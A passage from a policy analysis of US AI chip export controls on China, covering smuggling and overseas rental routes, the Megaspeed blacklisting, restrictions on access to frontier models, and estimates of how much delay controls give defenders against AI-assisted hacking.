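As described earlier, ChinaTalk estimated how much compute Chinese companies had obtained from abroad by each route. The table adds how the law treats each route.

| Route | H100-equivalents | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases | 460,000 | legal within the limits or with a licence | the same |
| Smuggling | 452,000 (range 193,500–1,345,000) | illegal | illegal |
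| Renting abroad | 1,026,000 (range 600,000–1,800,000) | mostly legal | licence needed above 12,000,000 TPP |

Smuggled and rented chips together make up more than half of ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million, which includes Chinese-made chips. These figures cover only the compute that Chinese companies obtained, so they don't measure how much the rules kept out. Chinese companies would presumably have bought far more chips if they could have ordered them openly. Rented chips outnumbered smuggled ones by about two to one, and until November renting required no deception. If BIS enforces the new rule well, the rule could therefore reduce China's access to compute more than a crackdown on smugglers would, though it could also push some customers from renting to smuggling.

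A smuggler usually needs a buyer who looks harmless. For example, a company in Singapore or Malaysia orders servers for its own data centre, then sends them on or rents them to a customer not named in the order. The Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, is poor at stopping this because it identifies companies by name. A blacklisted company could traditionally buy through a new subsidiary that wasn't on the list.

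In September 2025, BIS tried to fix this with a rule that automatically applies the same restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed companies (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Expands Entity List to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities*, 2025). But BIS suspended the rule that November, until 10 November 2026 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). It may not have returned. PRIA's *U.S. Blacklists 32 Firms from China, India Over Security Fears* lists a related 2026 government document that extends a suspension, and its number suggests it came out shortly before the November chip rule. Even in force, the 50% rule only helps if BIS knows who owns the buyer.

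### Megaspeed

The best-known suspected case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing capacity for AI and was one of Nvidia's biggest chip customers. It began as a spin-off of a Chinese gaming company. Since 2024, US officials have been investigating whether it helped Chinese customers get restricted chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that Megaspeed executive Alice Huang helped arrange $12 billion in chip deals with Nvidia, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. A headline in The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* mentions more than $7 billion in sales to China through her ties with Jensen Huang. ByteDance's Malaysian project costs about $28,000 per H100-equivalent. At that price, $7 billion to $12 billion would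 buy the equivalent of 250,000 to 430,000 H100s. The true number is probably lower, because older chips gave less computing power for the money. Still, one customer could account for a large part of the compute in ChinaTalk's estimates.

It isn't clear which part of Megaspeed's business, if any, broke the law. Sending chips to China would have been illegal, but keeping them in Southeast Asia and renting them to Chinese companies was generally legal until a new rule in November. The law firm Morrison Foerster says that the rule contains contestable assertions about the legality of some earlier arrangements.

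According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026), Commerce officials asked Nvidia in May 2025 for its records of sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put the company on its own list of customers it would not sell to. Around the same time, BIS agents inspected Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang. BIS did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List until 17 months later.

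In November 2026, BIS announced that it was adding Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List.

BIS will by default refuse any licence to sell them controlled goods. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the listing cites a "significant risk" of diversion but doesn't say that any took place. The listing may change little in practice, because the rule of 19 November already required a licence to send advanced chips to all three countries. The listing mainly makes refusal much more likely, and it also covers other American technology.

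Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubted that the listing would stop chip sales, because Nvidia's chips are made abroad and BIS had left out a footnote that normally extends such listings to foreign-made goods. BIS replied that its general rules for AI chips already cover those made abroad. BIS seems to have the better argument, since Morrison Foerster reports that the November rule kept the provision giving it authority over foreign-made chips wherever they are going.

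### Who enforces the rules?

BIS has the legal power to inspect foreign buyers, demand sales records, refuse licences and blacklist companies. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, decides on additions to the Entity List. Liang (2026) reports in *Megaspeed on US blacklist* that the Justice Department, which handles criminal cases, has taken over the lead in the Megaspeed investigation, and that Singapore is conducting its own.

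But BIS depends on chip sellers for everyday checking. The November rule requires data centres, chip factories and exporters to investigate who owns and controls their customers. They know more about these customers than BIS does, but a seller that asks fewer questions may sell more chips. Nvidia's refusal list shows that a seller can act before the government, but Nvidia may not have acted early enough, since the American investigation had started the year before.

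Lack of information alone can't explain why BIS didn't list Megaspeed sooner, because by mid-2025 BIS had asked for the sales records and questioned the executive. Politics seems to have mattered more. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that other departments had pushed for the listing and that "Commerce had the pen". Trump defended Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as being careful not to upset China. Rhodium Group also cites reports that Commerce paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that Megaspeed and the six other companies were the first additions to the Entity List since October 2025. BIS won't keep up with people who can register a new company in a few days if it adds no names for 13 months.

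Congress may soon require the agency to act. Members of both parties are trying to attach several export control bills to the annual defence bill, and OpenAI and other leading AI developers support the bills. One of them, the Chip Security Act, would require a way to verify where exported chips are. This would help against smuggling, because inspectors who visit a data centre currently can't easily tell what happens to the servers afterwards. It would not identify customers who use the chips remotely from China.

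### Controls on models

Chip controls limit what foreign developers can build, but the United States can also restrict who uses the models that American developers have already built. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *Sovereign by necessity?* explains that the order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. Companies and governments in allied countries lost access without warning.

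South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) reports that within two weeks the department allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 "trusted" American organisations, including many large companies. On the same day, OpenAI said it was limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners at the government's request. Fable probably returned soon afterwards, which would explain why the Moonshot employee who denied copying it gave 1 July as its release date.

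Restricting access to a model can keep attackers from using it and competitors from training on its answers, which neither chip rule does. But access restrictions don't affect developers that train their own models, and they can keep a defensive tool from the people who need it. The June order affected defenders in allied countries as much as anyone in China.

The government now has no standing classification for model weights, because the November rule removed the one that the AI Diffusion Rule had created. The June order shows that the government can still restrict a particular American model, with less notice than a published rule would give. It has no comparable power over Kimi K3.1 Pro or GLM-5.3, whose Chinese developers have already released the weights for anyone to download.

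## What can chip export controls prevent, and what can they not?

The November rule on remote access applies to data centres that provide Chinese companies with more than 12,000,000 TPP, or about 758 H100s. On the assumptions behind the forum estimate for Mythos (2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip, 40% of peak speed, 90 days), a developer that stayed just under this limit could do

758 × (2 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

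That is 264 times less than the estimate for Mythos. If the developer never gets more chips, it has to wait until better algorithms have cut the requirement by a factor of 264. How long this takes depends on the yearly gain in efficiency:

| Yearly gain | Wait | Counting from April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 9.5 years | late 2035 |
| 3 | 5.1 years | spring 2031 |
| 10 | 2.4 years | autumn 2028 |
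| 60 (includes copying) | 1.4 years | summer 2027 |

A patient developer could still download a strong open-weight model and train it for hacking without crossing the threshold. A budget of 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP is more than DeepSeek used to pre-train V3 and half of what it used for V4 Pro. It would also be enough for the million practice attempts at hacking tasks described earlier, though 758 H100s would take five to twenty months to run them.

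### What the calculation leaves out

Hardly any real developer fits this example, which assumes no other chips, no stronger model to learn from and only 90 days of training. Training for nine months instead would triple the total compute to 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and, at a threefold annual gain, shorten the wait from five years to four. Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, would shorten it further.

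The rule also doesn't affect the chips already in China, which ChinaTalk estimated at about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, half of them Chinese-made. That estimate may be low. *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article (Nanos, Dylan Patel and Sherman, 2026), reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. At the forum estimate's ratio of power to chips, 1.5 gigawatts would run about a million H100s, which is more than twice ChinaTalk's median estimate for smuggled chips but within its range.

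Nanos and colleagues draw part of their evidence from trade statistics. The value of Taiwanese servers that China reports importing is 75 times the value that Taiwan reports exporting to China. China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them, so a server that travels through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figure. The figures also include ordinary servers, which export controls do not restrict. But the servers that came through Malaysia and Indonesia had an average price of $350,000 to $450,000, which is hard to explain unless many of them contained AI chips. Nanos and colleagues add that Chinese companies may legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

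### Stopping or delaying a first model

Chip controls can no longer stop Chinese developers from reaching the level of Mythos Preview, because GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro are already roughly at that level. Stricter controls probably wouldn't have prevented this. Huawei's Horinger site could do a training run the size of Kimi K3's in about two to four weeks. Moonshot would also have needed chips for experiments, but China had those too.

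Huawei, however, has relied partly on foreign manufacturing for its chips. According to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC illicitly made nearly three million dies for Huawei's Ascend chips in 2023 and 2024. If export controls had been perfectly enforced from the start, China would have had far fewer chips of its own.

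Controls can cause delay, and it is possible to say roughly how much. On the earlier assumption that the leaders' effective compute grows twelvefold a year, a follower that loses half its training compute falls behind by a further

log 2 / log 12 ≈ 0.28 years,

or a little over three months. To add a full year, the controls would have to cut its compute by a factor of 12. The delay would be shorter if the follower made up for some of the lost compute by copying, and longer if the leaders' growth slowed.

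### How many developers, and how many attackers?

The new rule will probably reduce the number of Chinese companies that can train a leading model from scratch. A lab such as Moonshot would have to rent a very large cluster abroad, which has already become harder. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, that data centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips, and that banks have paused loans for such projects.

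In October, ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reported a forecast that the computing capacity China rents abroad would grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If the rule prevents that growth, it will deny China about as much compute as ChinaTalk counted inside the country.

But a single developer can spread dangerous hacking skills by publishing a model's weights. Anyone can download GLM-5.3 and run it on about ten H100s, and no chip rule could realistically keep ten H100s from a criminal group. Bresnick (2026), a commentator on the chip trade, argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that the infrastructure behind America's advantage in chips and cloud services also helps Chinese models spread. The November rule restricts compute for Chinese companies,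 so it doesn't seem to cover an American cloud company that hosts a Chinese open-weight model for its own customers.

Developers headquartered outside the embargoed countries are also mostly free to train what they like. A British or Korean company can rent 200,000 H100s if it can pay for them. A supplier needs a licence to ship chips to Brazil, but the 12,000,000 TPP limit doesn't apply to Brazilian customers. In *The Gulf Is America's Next AI Security Test*, Dent (2026) calls the new rules the most serious effort so far to close the loopholes, but thinks that significant ones remain and that the Gulf states will be the next test. For most other countries, cost is a bigger obstacle than American law. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier systems, according to *Sovereign by necessity?*, and the cost of a leading model grows by a factor of 2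 to 3.5 each year.

The threshold does not prevent an ordinary attack campaign. At the prices UK AISI reported for GLM-5.2, 758 H100s could make nearly 800 attack attempts a day, each using 100 million tokens. Controls can limit very large operations that depend on China's own supply of compute, such as Patel's million hackers. If strict enforcement halved China's compute, it would also halve the number of agents China could run at once.

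### The lead at the next level

Export controls should matter more for models well beyond Mythos, if those models need much more compute. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* says GPT-4 was trained on about 25,000 chips and cites expert estimates that training a leading model could take millions by 2030. A smuggling ring can plausibly move 25,000 chips but would struggle to move millions, and Huawei doesn't have enough memory to build that many replacements.

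Rhodium Group has estimated how different policies would change the compute gap, which it defines as the compute installed in the United States divided by all the compute available to Chinese firms. In its transactional scenario, President Trump lets Chinese companies rent American compute, but only through the large American cloud companies. In its strict scenario, the administration and Congress enforce the controls on remote access and smuggling, and withdraw the licences for H200 chips. Its estimates for 2030 depend heavily on how fast China expands its own chip production.

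| Policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030, weak Chinese production | Gap in 2030, strong Chinese production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Rhodium says strict enforcement widens the 2027 gap from 6 times to 12 times. In either scenario, it says, a coherent policy requires first ending smuggling and unregulated remote access. It thinks the most likely outcome is an incoherent policy somewhere between the two, because the White House fears Chinese retaliation and the influence of its technology advisers keeps rising and falling.

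By the same formula as before, raising the gap from 6-fold to 12-fold adds about three months to the lag. In 2030, strict enforcement would add about six months more to the lag than the transactional approach if Chinese chip production is weak, and about two and a half months more if it is strong. Other forecasts are similar. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, expects the American lead to grow to nine months, from between three and six, now that the US government and the labs have acted against smuggling, renting and distillation at once. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state outlet Global Times, cites a CNBC report that the gap between leading models could widen through 2027.

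National compute totals may exaggerate the effect of the controls, because a developer can only use the compute it has. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that the important quantity is how much compute a country concentrates in one project. In its scenario, China puts two-thirds of its compute into a single national effort while American compute stays spread across companies. If the largest American lab had a fifth of the American total, it would have less than four times as much compute as the Chinese project, even with Rhodium's 12-fold national gap. A government willing to disrupt its AI industry for one excellent hacking model could therefore escape much of the controls' effect.

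### Three million H200s

Shortly after the Trump administration announced in December 2025 that it would allow H200 sales to China, McGuire estimated the effect of the opposite policy, selling freely. He found that if Nvidia sold three million H200s to China in 2026, China would get more computing power that year than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. He assumed that Nvidia would make 6.75 million chips in 2026, so the sales would take up about 9% of the computing power it produced. He used the high end of public estimates for Chinese production, which makes the effect of the sales look smaller.

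Later figures broadly support the estimate. Three million H200s would add more than three times as much compute as Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2026 (880,000 H100-equivalents). They would also slightly exceed ChinaTalk's total for all the compute Chinese companies have at home and abroad.

McGuire also asked what would happen if Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance each got a quarter of the chips. With 750,000 H200s in one place, each company would have had a data centre about three times as powerful as the largest then operating, and could have done the 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP run in 24 days. That would have put the four Chinese companies in the same position as the five American labs, at least for a run of this size.

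Sales haven't come close to this scale so far, so the estimate is best read as how much the United States could still give up by allowing them.

### Anthropic's case for a protected lead

In its May policy paper, Anthropic argues that the United States has limited time to secure its advantage. The company thinks the country may be able to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" if it blocks smuggling, offshore access and distillation. Anthropic gives three reasons that relate to hacking.

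Chip export controls can affect who finds software flaws first. If a Chinese lab had built a model like Mythos Preview first, the Chinese state would have been the first to use it to look for flaws in American infrastructure. Even a short American lead can prevent this if it is reliable. Anthropic also fears that labs in a close race will skip safety work, and that governments will be reluctant to make them do it. It expects China to be more willing to talk about AI safety when America is well ahead.

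The lead also matters to people who want to slow AI down at home. Rhodium Group describes the argument that if AI that builds its own successors is dangerous enough to need speed limits, America can accept those limits only if China slows down too. Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. One such wait would use up two to three months of lead, which is about what America gains from doubling the compute gap. Strict controls could therefore provide enough lead for one pause of this length, but probably not for one before every new generation of models.

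It is harder to see how the leaders would gain a two-year lead. Because their effective compute grows twelvefold a year, a 12-month lead requires 12 times the follower's training compute, which fits Rhodium's strict scenario for 2027. A 24-month lead requires 144 times as much as the follower has. Anthropic would presumably answer that this calculation assumes both sides have equally good algorithms, and that stopping distillation would remove much of what has kept Chinese labs close.

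Critics can also point out that in August 2026 Goujon and colleagues rated the G7 countries and their partners dominant in chips but at parity with China in AI models. If a large advantage in chips hasn't produced a large advantage in models, a larger one may not either. Supporters reply that the government never enforced the controls properly. Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, accuse Washington of "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes" while claiming that it wants to win. Both explanations are plausible, and the next year should help distinguish between them if BIS enforces the November rule.

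### Does a compute lead compound?

The most ambitious argument for controls is that a lead in compute will grow by itself. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments on chips, so a lab with more chips finds more of these algorithms, which then make each chip more useful. As AI models take over more of the research, the lab with more chips can also run more of those models. Anthropic concludes that an advantage in compute "compounds into algorithmic advantage", and then into a durable lead in AI.

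Whether the leader's advantage keeps growing depends on how quickly ideas spread. Suppose a leader has 12 times a follower's compute and improves its algorithms fourfold a year, while the follower improves its own threefold. After three years, the gap in effective compute has grown from 12 to 28 times, and it will keep growing. Now suppose the follower gets every one of the leader's ideas six months late. It lacks only the last six months of improvement, a factor of two, so the gap stays at 24 times.

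So far, hacking skill has looked more like the second case. The measured lag shrank between 2025 and 2026, even though American labs were increasingly using AI in their research. Chinese labs learned from publications and from the models' outputs, and American labs have begun to restrict both. If the best models stay inside the companies that built them, followers will have less to copy, and the compounding argument will become stronger.

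Rhodium Group sees the main disagreement in American policy as one over how suddenly AI will advance. People who expect a sudden change once models can build their successors without human help want the strictest controls now, because a few months could decide who stays ahead. Those who expect gradual progress see less reason to hurry. Even a compounding lead in AI research has limited value to an attacker, because breaking into a company that has left its remote login open doesn't become ten times easier when a model is ten times better at research.

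### Self-reliance and leverage

Jensen Huang can again argue the other side as Nvidia's chief executive. Tatlow (2026), in *Jensen Huang is back for Nvidia—and for US national security*, reports that the board reinstated him on 23 November, 11 days after removing him, and said it had consulted senior government officials. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) reports that he told Congress at the start of December that Nvidia had broken no trade laws. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had presented Huang's removal as a win for Anthropic's "safetyist" allies.

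Opponents of tighter controls argue, in Rhodium Group's summary, that they speed up China's move to its own chips and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American ones. On this view, selling chips helps the United States stay ahead, because a Chinese industry that builds on Nvidia's hardware and software brings in revenue, and its dependence might be useful in a later dispute. BIS (2026) used similar language when it relaxed its policy on the H200, calling the change necessary to secure the benefits of American leadership in AI.

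Some evidence supports the claim about self-reliance. *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, 2026) describes a report that found Chinese companies had benefited from the restrictions. Chinese analysts told Tao that tighter controls could partly limit access to advanced computing power, but that demand for cheap AI services could speed the switch to domestic chips. Parekh cites a New York Times report that Huawei, which Trump tried to cripple in his first term, is now central to China's AI effort.

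Anthropic replies that China was trying to become self-sufficient long before the American controls. Its Made in China 2025 programme and national chip investment fund both predate them. An executive at a large Chinese cloud company dismissed the idea that imported chips would slow China's own efforts, and called the effect of supplying them "huge, really huge". McGuire adds that Huawei is too far behind for this to matter soon. He estimates that even if Huawei made a hundred times as many chips by 2027, it would produce less than half as much computing power as Nvidia.

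Rhodium's figures allow a more direct test. Suppose Huang is completely right that strict controls lead to strong Chinese production and the transactional approach leads to weak production. America's lead in 2030 is then fivefold under either policy, but in 2027 it is 12 times under strict controls and 7 times under the alternative. Even then, strict controls would leave America no worse off by 2030 and give it a larger lead in the meantime. The disadvantage would come afterwards, when China could expand without American chips. How much this matters depends on whether the next four years are more important than the ten after them, and Anthropic and Huang disagree about that. Huang told Axios in July that AI is not "a race with an endpoint".

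The leverage argument is weaker for chips than for rented compute. Nvidia can't take back an H200 after delivering it, and the chip will work for years whatever happens to relations between America and China. America could only threaten to withhold the next generation. Beijing seems to have noticed the danger, since it has discouraged companies from using Nvidia chips in China. An American cloud company can cut off a customer the same day and can see roughly how many chips the customer uses and for how long. This is the best argument for Rhodium's transactional scenario. But monitoring chip use wouldn't reliably show whether a customer was training a model to hack, because practice on hacking tasks looks much like other reinforcement learning on code.

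### What delay is worth

If controls mainly give defenders more time, their value for security depends on how defenders use it. Firefox is the best example of using it well. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers, with access to Mythos Preview, fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in April as in an average month of 2025. Firefox also updates itself on most computers, so the fixes reach users quickly.

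Many organisations install fixes much more slowly. The table below shows how many machines are safe from a newly repaired flaw by the time attackers get a model that can exploit it, assuming the remaining unpatched machines get the fix at a steady rate. Four months is roughly the time between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3, and seven months includes the extra delay that doubling the compute gap might cause.

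| Average time to install a fix | Safe after 4 months | Safe after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 98% | more than 99% |
| 3 months | 74% | 90% |
| 12 months | 28% | 44% |
| never | 0% | 0% |

The extra three months do little for the fastest organisations, which are already safe, and nothing for those that never patch. They most help organisations that patch at a moderate pace. If an organisation takes three months on average to install a patch, the extra time cuts its share of vulnerable machines from 26% to 10%. Halving its installation time would help it more, leaving 7% vulnerable after four months without export controls.

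The calculation also assumes that somebody has found and repaired the flaw at the start. *Sovereign by necessity?* suggests that the immediate problem may be that AI finds flaws faster than organisations can fix them. In that case, more time with the model adds to the list of known flaws, but the maintainers' capacity limits how quickly they can be repaired.

As a defence, Huang proposed to Axios in July that Anthropic offer Mythos to everyone and harden it through testing and rapid fixes, since "open models are available anyhow". This was premature, because no tested open model came close to Mythos at writing exploits, and holding Mythos back still denied attackers something they couldn't get elsewhere. By December he was mostly right, because attackers could download models of about that level. Restricting Mythos Preview itself would now hinder defenders more than it protected them.

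The delay from export controls helps least against today's most common attacks. *Sovereign by necessity?* notes that the AI-run campaigns seen so far relied on unpatched systems, default passwords and services left open to the internet. Organisations have known how to fix these problems for decades, and those that still haven't are unlikely to do so just because a Chinese lab is seven months behind instead of four.
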